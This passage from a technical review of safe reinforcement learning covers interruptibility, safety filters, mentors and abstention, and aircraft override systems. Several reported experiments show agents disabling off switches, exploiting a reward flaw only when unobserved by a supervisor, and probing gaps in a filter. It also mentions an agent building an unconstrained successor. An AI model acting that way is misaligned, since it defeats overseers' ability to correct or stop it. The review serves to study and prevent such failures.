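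"Safely Interruptible Agents" also addresses the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down because it would lose reward. The paper describes an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and proves that this agent can be made safely interruptible. No computer could run the agent, so the proof shows only that great capability doesn't logically require resistance to interruption.

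A learning agent shouldn't always ignore interruptions. If operators switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong note that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Experiments with simulated oversight and off switches

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment where a supervisor relies on an imperfect simulation. The agent chooses to do a task in reality or in simulation, and ends up in the other 10 per cent of the time. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the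 real task and the agent gets −3.

The last column of the table follows from these rules. The honest policy is included for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
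| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Empirical Sarsa followed the state incentive and avoided the place where the supervisor intervenes. The evolution strategy also followed the policy incentive, so it behaved well in the test and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see them trying to exploit the flaw and recognize that the reward needs fixing.

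*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes two other environments. In the off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path leads through a cell where it has a 50 per cent chance of being held until the episode ends. A button on a longer route disables this interruption. In the whisky-and-gold environment, the agent can pick up whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but the whisky makes it act at random 90 per cent of the time.

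In Langlois and Everitt's versions of these tasks, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both tasks, because each either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them.

Designers can get both results by recording the two kinds of change differently. If the robot's log contains the action it chose after drinking, its stumbling looks like a property of the world, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. If the log contains the executed action during an interruption, Q-learning treats the interruption as its own choice and has no incentive to disable the switch. In experiments with neural networks by Leike and colleagues, Rainbow, a variant of deep Q-learning, ignored the off switch as the theory predicts, but only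 after they changed the program to record the executed action. A2C, which learns only about the policy it is currently following, learned to press the button that disables the switch.

Leike and colleagues had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is on-policy, like A2C, or off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ignores overrides.

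This theory does not fully cover policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, on a choice between actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to choose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest of any method tested. Langlois and Everitt leave explaining its behaviour exactly to future work. Many robotics researchers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer policy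 gradient method, so experiments are a better guide for them than these theorems.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

If an agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the filter brakes at 5 m/s² instead, the training log can pair the outcome with either action. Data logged with the proposed action describe the vehicle together with its filter, while data logged with the executed action describe the vehicle alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends using the executed action to train the critic, the network that estimates returns, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to actions that the machine never took. Using the proposed action is also valid if the filter will stay in place, and Oh and colleagues assume this choice when they prove that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best safe return.

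On-policy methods change the probability of actions that the policy proposed, so *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that the log must contain the proposed action. Off-policy methods can use either the proposed action or the filter's, and can treat the filter's action as expert advice. *FAITH* (2026), a method tested on humanoid robots and other systems, trains a PPO policy on its own proposed actions and the rewards that follow filtering. It adds no safety term to the task reward, and the policy adapts to the filter by experiencing its interventions.

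Recording proposals has a drawback that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits a wheel's speed to 1 and the best speed is 0.5. Proposals of 2, 3 and 5 all become 1 and earn the same reward. An accurate critic is therefore flat above 1, so an agent that proposes 3 gets no signal to go lower. Errors in the critic can help by chance if they create a slope there.

Engineers can instead build the filter into the policy as its last layer, so that the critic evaluates only safe actions. But changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 still produces a speed of 1, so the learning signal disappears in the policy instead of the critic. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm in this design than when they treated the filter as part of the environment. After they added remedies to both designs, the built-in filter performed as well or better in a range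 of environments. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the two designs produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which estimate the value of states and not of individual actions.

The usual remedy is a penalty for each correction:

reward − w · ‖u_proposed − u_executed‖².

With w = 1, proposals of 2, 3 and 5 now incur penalties of 1, 4 and 16 points, so the agent can tell which way to change its proposals. The penalty needn't lower the best achievable return, because an agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action directly.

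*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing can stop learning altogether if the filter maps much of the action range to the same action early in training. A correction penalty restored the learning signal, but one run in ten still stalled with both the penalty and a critic trained on executed actions.

### Dependence on the filter

An agent that trains behind a filter never observes what its unsafe proposals would have done, so its policy can perform well with the filter and be useless or dangerous without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this with a simulated quadcopter flying a figure eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. They trained PPO agents with and without a filter, then tested each agent under both conditions. The highest possible return was 250, and α is the weight of the correction penalty.

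| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agent with α = 1 had the highest return with the filter but lost 85 per cent of that return without it. Raising α to 10 removed this dependence with almost no loss of return on average, although the unfiltered results then varied widely. Every agent, including those with the largest penalties, still broke the limits when it flew without the filter. A high return without the filter is therefore not evidence that engineers can safely remove it.

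Adding a filter only at deployment also reduces performance. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched on a filter for the agents that had trained without one, those agents lost 5 to 10 per cent of their return. Part of this loss is probably unavoidable, because the figure-of-eight path extended slightly beyond the position limits and only an unfiltered agent could follow it exactly. Robots that learn from human demonstrations have a related problem. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, notes that a filter's corrections can push the robot away from the behaviour it learned. It proposes collecting more varied demonstrations as a remedy.

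Agents trained with the filter, safe starting positions and the correction penalty broke the limits in about 0.2 per cent of training steps, compared with 83 per cent for agents with neither filter nor penalty. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find an action. Agents with the filter and safe starting positions also needed only 40 per cent as many steps to pass a return of 200. Each step took about five times as long with all the changes, so needing fewer steps matters more on a real machine than in a fast simulator. On a real quadcopter, the return was 316 with α = 1, compared with 264 for an agent trained with neither filter nor penalty and 312 for one trained with a violation penalty. The violation penalty therefore gave most of the improvement without the filter, but the agent trained with it broke the limits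 more than twice as often during training as the filtered agent.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) similarly reports faster learning for a drifting vehicle, with fewer corrections as training went on. The policy may still be unsafe without the filter, because the few remaining corrections may prevent crashes.

### Ending the episode at each intervention

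Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, wanted an agent that could eventually drive without its safety filter. They trained small race cars with the filter on, and it steered back towards the centre of the track whenever the agent's action would take the car out of the safe region. The learning algorithm treated each intervention as the end of an episode, but the car drove on without a reset. The only reward signal was a penalty of 1 point for each intervention.

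In simulation, these agents trained for 6,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for agents that learned by crashing. On one track, they completed 95 per cent of their test laps without the supervisor, compared with 70 per cent for the conventional agents. The supervisor was still useful, because these agents failed the other 5 per cent of laps without it. A physical car learned to drive in two laps, or about ten minutes, without a crash.

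This reward worked because the cars drove at a constant speed. If the agent could control the speed, it could avoid every penalty by standing still. Ending the episode after an intervention can also backfire when each step carries a penalty. An agent that expects to lose 40 more points would gain by provoking an intervention that deducts 1 point and ends the episode.

Penalising interventions gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid triggering the filter. If the filter is sound, the agent can do this only by proposing safe actions or going where it needs fewer corrections. If the filter misses some dangerous actions, the agent can also avoid the penalty by finding them.

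### A person as the supervisor

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human oversight on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The program then substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training. They chose catastrophes that a player can still avert at the last moment, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong.

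In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An early version of the Blocker failed there because the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

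A comparison agent was penalized for catastrophes, but nothing blocked its actions after the human phase, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. An agent with a Blocker still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes after it had mastered the game. Removing the randomness from its choices didn't help while it continued to learn, but the attempts ceased when the researchers also stopped the learning. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need its Blocker long after it appears to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

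*Trial without Error* estimates the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the human labour was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 involved one. Starting with such an agent would have raised the labour to 110 days, because the person would have had to wait much longer for each example. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimate is at least a year. A program could reduce the labour by calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, but it would have to recognise every new kind of catastrophe in time.

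## Exploring when the hazards are unknown

All the methods described so far start from some knowledge of the hazards. The person who watched the Atari games could recognise a catastrophe before it happened, and other methods start with, for example, a failure set, a model of the environment, or a safe seed with a limit on how quickly safety can change around it. An agent in an unfamiliar place may have none of these. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Heaven or Hell problem, in which an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, so the agent needs either an extra assumption or outside help.

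### Why an agent that must become optimal keeps taking risks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied an agent that has no such help and must still eventually learn to act optimally. It can't rule out any computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. What happens next may depend on the agent's whole history, and nobody resets the environment after a mistake.

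The value of a policy is its expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V(h) be the value of the agent's policy after the history h, and V\*(h) the best value any policy could achieve from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history grows, with probability 1.

A weaker version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. An agent can satisfy both versions despite past mistakes. For example, a rover stuck at the bottom of a crater satisfies them because no policy could do better from there.

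Cohen and colleagues call an environment dangerous if the agent always has further opportunities to destroy itself. More exactly, some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and from it the agent could follow a plan that, within a fixed number of steps, would destroy it with at least some fixed probability ε. A rover that passes a cliff edge every day is in such an environment. The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1.

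Suppose the rover has driven over the edge n − 1 times, possibly zero, and never does so again. A second environment could match the real one until the nth attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so the rover has to become optimal there too. But a rover that never makes the nth attempt sees the same things in both environments and so behaves identically. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available every day, but the rover always gets less and the gap never closes, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. An agent that meets the strong condition must therefore carry out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

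If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000.

The exact conclusion is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that no such recurring opportunity to cause it remains. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. Under the weaker kind of optimality, opportunities may continue, but not at a steady rate. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Because he never tried, he could never be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful.

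### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns an infinite run and puts no upper bound on the time before the agent comes to harm. An agent could therefore work safely for longer than anyone needs it without contradicting the theorem.

"Incapacitated" also covers an unharmed agent that has no way to destroy itself. If a sound safety filter blocks every plan that would destroy the agent, the theorem holds without any harm. The agent may keep proposing to drive over the cliff forever, as long as the filter keeps overriding it. Cohen and colleagues note that a chess program can't destroy itself either, and nobody would call it incapacitated for that reason.

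The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. The proof requires the rover to consider it possible that the nth fall leads to paradise. The methods that expand an initial safe region rule out such environments by assuming that safety changes gradually.

Finally, the theorem does not apply to agents with weaker goals. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In a simplified example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100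 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 per cent. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent chooses the first action instead. It may miss a better reward, but the same reasoning can keep it away from a cliff. Whether it does depends on the agent's prior beliefs, so giving up asymptotic optimality allows safe behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

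### Handing exploration to a mentor

A mentor is a person or program that the designers trust to act safely. The mentor serves as the fallback policy, although the agent has no reliable model in which to simulate what the mentor would do. Acting safely as a mentor is easier than blocking another agent's dangerous actions. For example, a pilot may never make some fatal combination of control movements because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet might not recognise it as fatal when a machine begins it.

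Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It estimates how much it would learn from watching a mentor act for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Since its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of a handover goes to zero. Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

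They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in 6.7 per cent of steps. But the guarantee covers only exploration. When Mentee acts on what it has learned, a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap.

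Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, closed this gap with a pessimistic agent. It considers the most probable models of the world, enough to cover a chosen share of its beliefs, such as 95 per cent, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. If every plan might earn nothing, the mentor acts instead. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event from a broad class, even if nobody has described that event to it. Its performance eventually reaches the mentor's, but the proof does not show how long this takes.

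### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, for a large L that the designers choose. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it believes that a new scheme could improve them only slightly but might reduce them a great deal.

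Suppose the agent gives probability p to the reward dropping to −L now and staying there. The value it predicts is then at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less. With L = 1,000, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough to trigger the takeover.

The probability p comes from the agent's prior, which mixes all programs that could produce its observations and rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. For any simple test of the agent's history, such as whether it has ever opened a certain valve, the mixture includes a program that copies the real world until the valve opens and then gives a reward of −L forever. No observation can refute this program while the valve stays shut. If the test takes K bits to write down, the program has roughly 2⁻ᴷ times the weight of the real world. If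 L is large enough, this small probability lowers the value of opening the valve below −1, so the agent either does something else or yields to the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the test, the agent never makes the event happen before a mentor does. The guarantee covers every sufficiently simple event at once, including hazards that nobody thought of, which an ordinary failure set leaves out. The protection fades as mentors set precedents. The agent may cause the nth occurrence only if n · log₂²(n + 1) is greater than L/2^(K + C). If that ratio is 100, mentors must have caused the first nine.

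The required L doubles with each additional bit of K + C. An L of 1,000 protects only against events for which K + C is below 10, while a 100-bit test needs an L above 10³⁰.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, if no random turn is in progress, one begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The share of time spent in these turns goes to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, they would take up about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, 26 per cent around the billionth and 4 per cent around the trillionth.

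In return, the agent learns to do at least about as well as the best mentor. Among the first T steps, the number at which its prospects are noticeably worse than the mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. But the constants are very large. The proof bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The sum can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is uninformative while this term is larger than T. With L = 1,000, that lasts for about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, or nearly 7 billion years at a thousand steps a second. A real agent might learn much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A larger L protects against more hazards but delays the performance guarantee further.

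Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits:

- The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a result would require more skill than any mentor has, the agent may be unable to pursue it.
- The mentors must never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that the agent created.
- The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be powerless to stop.

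### Asking for help in unfamiliar places

The performance guarantee for Golden Handcuffs compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's present situation. An agent already in a trap could pass this comparison, so only the separate safety guarantee keeps the agent out of traps. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure, which compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the agent falls into a trap at the first step, this measure counts the reward it loses at every step it spends there. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), dealt with avoiding catastrophe but not with earning reward.

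Their algorithm keeps a list of states in which it asked for help, with the mentor's action in each. When a default learning algorithm proposes an action, the agent looks for the nearest listed state where the mentor took that action. If that state is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. This works only if an action that is right in one state is nearly as good in similar states. For example, if the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray grew from 3 to 3.1 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent.

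With n variables describing the state, both the lost reward and the number of requests for help grow no faster than about

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

If we ignore the other factors, the agent would ask the mentor for help about 32,000 times in a million steps with one variable, and 530,000 times with ten. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but with many variables it would rely on the mentor for a very long time.

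### Declining without a supervisor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits by running a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

They assume that

- abstaining is always safe;
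- the policy earns a positive reward on one fully familiar input, which they place at the origin;
- the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, where L is now a Lipschitz constant;
- the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the agent's choices don't affect what it meets next.

The agent is given L, T (the number of rounds) and the size of the noise in its rewards. It always abstains on inputs farther than about ln T from the origin. It divides the nearer inputs into small boxes and commits in each box until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, after which it always abstains in that box. It therefore makes mistakes, but only near enough to the origin that no single mistake can reduce its reward by much more than L · ln T, which is about 13 when L = 1 and T = 500,000.

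The expected regret, the reward lost compared with always making the better choice, is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) · (ln T)^(n + 1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ describes the noise and n is the number of variables in an input. The first term is the cost of learning near the origin, and the second is the cost of abstaining far from it. For any fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero. As a practical promise the bound is weak. If L + σ² and the hidden constant are both 1, the first term drops below T only after about 24 million rounds with one variable, and after about 10³⁹⁰ rounds with ten.

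Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution can't always succeed. Suppose every input is at distance T from the origin, and committing either earns 1 every time or loses LT − 1. A single attempt could lose about as much as the agent would forgo by always abstaining, so no algorithm can make the average loss go to zero in both cases.

In simulations with one variable and up to 500,000 rounds, a standard algorithm that explores without caution did extremely badly when extreme inputs were common and the policy was harmful on them, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. The cautious algorithm also did well when the policy worked everywhere, although it then gave up reward unnecessarily. With the Cauchy distribution used in the simulations, about 4.8 per cent of inputs lie beyond ln T when T is 500,000, so the agent would forgo roughly 24,000 of a possible 500,000 points.

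A delivery robot that can refuse an order before setting out fits this model fairly well, but an aircraft doesn't, because doing nothing in flight isn't safe and each action changes the next situation. The model also has no permanent traps, since any finite loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough.

### What each approach gives up

| Approach | Long-run performance | Mentor | Where it applies |
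|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotically optimal agent | Optimal from wherever it ends up | None | Any computable environment |
| Golden Handcuffs | At least about as good as the best mentor | Needed less and less often | Any computable environment with rewards from 0 to 1 |
| Asking for help | Nearly as good as the mentor | Needed less and less often | Fully observed states, where similar states call for similar actions |
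| Abstention | Nearly the better of committing and abstaining | None | Separate decisions with a safe way to decline |

Golden Handcuffs is very general, but it needs a mentor and is not asymptotically optimal. Abstention removes the need for a mentor by giving up most of that generality. For a robot that has to act in a sequence of changing situations, using a mentor is usually more realistic, provided one is available and is safe.

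None of these algorithms can run at scale and keep its guarantee. No computer can run Golden Handcuffs exactly, because its prior includes every program. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the computable method of Cohen and Hutter as still very slow, and they have not tested their own agent. The Mentee experiment relied on approximate planning in a world of 100 cells. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is. The abstention algorithm runs on a laptop, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables.

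Engineers can still use the idea of handing over control in unfamiliar situations. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for agents that must decide when to act alone and when to call an expert. The agents train without access to the expert and are then tested in a changed environment.

Replacing the mentor with a learned model of the mentor's behaviour, and penalising the agent for departing from it, would take fewer resources. Developers already train language models in a similar way, by keeping them close to a model that only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show in theory that this constraint becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Language models in 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but a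 fine-tuning experiment on one gave some evidence that the problem could matter in practice.

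## Override systems in aircraft and data centres

The override system with the longest public record on fighter aircraft supervises a human pilot rather than a learning agent, and takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Engineers have since applied similar supervision to learned controllers in a test aircraft and in the cooling plants of buildings and data centres. These systems run on real machines, so their records include problems that simulations often leave out, such as needless interventions and conflicting limits.

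### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Lyons, Ho and colleagues define controlled flight into terrain as a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. The pilot may be disoriented, or may have fainted under the forces of a hard turn. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

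The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in autumn 2014. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. As in the rollout check described earlier, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this recovery, and the pilot keeps control as long as that path would clear the terrain by a set margin.

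How high the last safe moment is depends on the dive. Suppose an aircraft flies at speed v = 200 m/s and can bend its path upwards with a net acceleration of 4g, four times that of gravity. Pulling out of a dive at angle θ then takes a height of

v²(1 − cos θ)/(4g).

The aircraft loses 137 m pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 510 m pulling out of a 60-degree dive. If it first needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 200 m or 346 m, respectively. The recovery must then start at about 340 m for the 30-degree dive and 860 m for the 60-degree dive, plus the margin. With the wings already level and a descent of only 5 degrees, 4 m is enough. A fixed floor of 860 m would cover all three cases, but it would also ban low flying.

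In real flights, the system can take over at considerable heights. Popular Science describes two flights over Nevada in which the pilot lost consciousness. The system took over at about 2,600 feet (790 m) in one and 4,000 feet (1,220 m) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

The designers' first priority is to do no harm, their second is not to impede the pilot, and their third is to prevent collisions. In the FAA VAIL project's guide to such systems, the most important requirement is that the system doesn't make safety worse. The developers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

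This order can save more lives than it loses if needless interventions lead pilots to switch the system off. For example, a system that prevents 98 per cent of crashes when it is on, but is off during one flight in ten, prevents about 88 per cent overall if every flight is equally risky. A less sensitive system that prevents 92 per cent and always stays on would prevent more.

A wider margin gives more protection but causes more needless activations, while a more accurate prediction can improve protection and reduce needless activations. Tests in 2010 included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Engineers then adjusted the predicted paths, the recoveries, the altitude margins and the pilot's controls to widen protection and reduce needless activations.

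AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the current total may be higher. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also counts 12 F-16s, plus three F-22s, one of them flown by a disoriented pilot over Alaska in June 2020. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Air Force technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in May 2026.

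AFRL also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of controlled flights into terrain. The list of saves can't confirm this estimate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

The record is good evidence that a simple recovery can work in real emergencies. It is much weaker evidence about learning agents, because a trained pilot seldom needs the system, while an agent rewarded for flying low would reach the boundary on almost every flight.

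### Learned pilots on the X-62A

On the X-62A the roles are reversed, with software flying the aircraft and a person ready to take over. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had each flown their own algorithms on it, always with a safety pilot on board. DARPA had planned to begin with smaller aircraft but skipped that phase, which saved a year or more.

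The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Some included nose-to-nose engagements with a human-piloted F-16. In earlier simulated dogfights, algorithms had beaten a military pilot without losing once.

According to the U.S. Air Force, high risk and the lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of aircraft like the X-62A. The X-62A's safety pilots could disengage the software independently but never had to during the dogfights. FLYING reports that the software also followed all the training rules.

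Twenty-one flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of them, the true rate of necessary interventions could still be as high as about 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. A human safety pilot also needs time to react. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 400 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 800 m during a two-second reaction, so the rules must keep the aircraft far enough apart to allow for it.

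It isn't public whether these precautions hurt the agents' combat performance. Officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that the agents "performed well in general" but withheld their win/loss ratio on national security grounds. The agents may have lost fights because they had to keep their distance, or the limits may have made no difference.

The Air Force intends to use the results to develop uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. With nobody on board to disengage the software, an automatic monitor and fallback would have to replace the safety pilot.

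### What the F3269 standard requires

ASTM, an international standards organisation, covers this kind of arrangement in its standard F3269. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that engineers haven't developed under the usual aviation safety processes, including machine learning. It calls the safety filter's job run-time assurance and the fallback policy a recovery function. An appendix uses ground collision avoidance as an example, with the pilot as the untrusted component.

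Designers must work out where the protection applies. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of states in which each recovery function works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, the protected region is

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

A system is inside the protected region only when at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work. Suppose a drone can fly home if its battery is at least 30 per cent charged, or land at once if it is over open ground, and its monitor needs a satellite signal. Above a crowded street with a 20 per cent charge, the drone can do neither, so it is outside the protected region even if the signal is perfect. The designer must ensure that the drone never operates outside this region.

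The standard also separates the limit that the system must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the recovery function takes over. The gap between them has to allow for every delay in sensing, deciding and switching. Designers must also

- develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to the level of assurance that a safety assessment calls for;
- prevent dangerous jolts when control changes hands;
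- detect and handle failures in the safety components themselves;
- give the recovery function only data that the system has checked.

ASTM also recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent rapid switching, and avoid using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. Its emphasis differs from that of Auto GCAS, whose designers put avoiding nuisance activations above recovery. The difference makes sense, because a trained pilot is usually right and an unproven algorithm may not be.

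After certification, a manufacturer can upgrade the complex function with fewer changes to the approval. But the standard leaves the hardest task to the designer, which is finding the states from which the recovery function succeeds. When ASTM wrote this version, it noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

### Google's cooling controller

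Data centres use a lot of electricity to remove the heat their computers produce. Google (2016) announced that machine learning from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. At that stage the software only made recommendations, and operators decided whether to carry them out. The operators found this laborious, so the developers let the software control the equipment directly.

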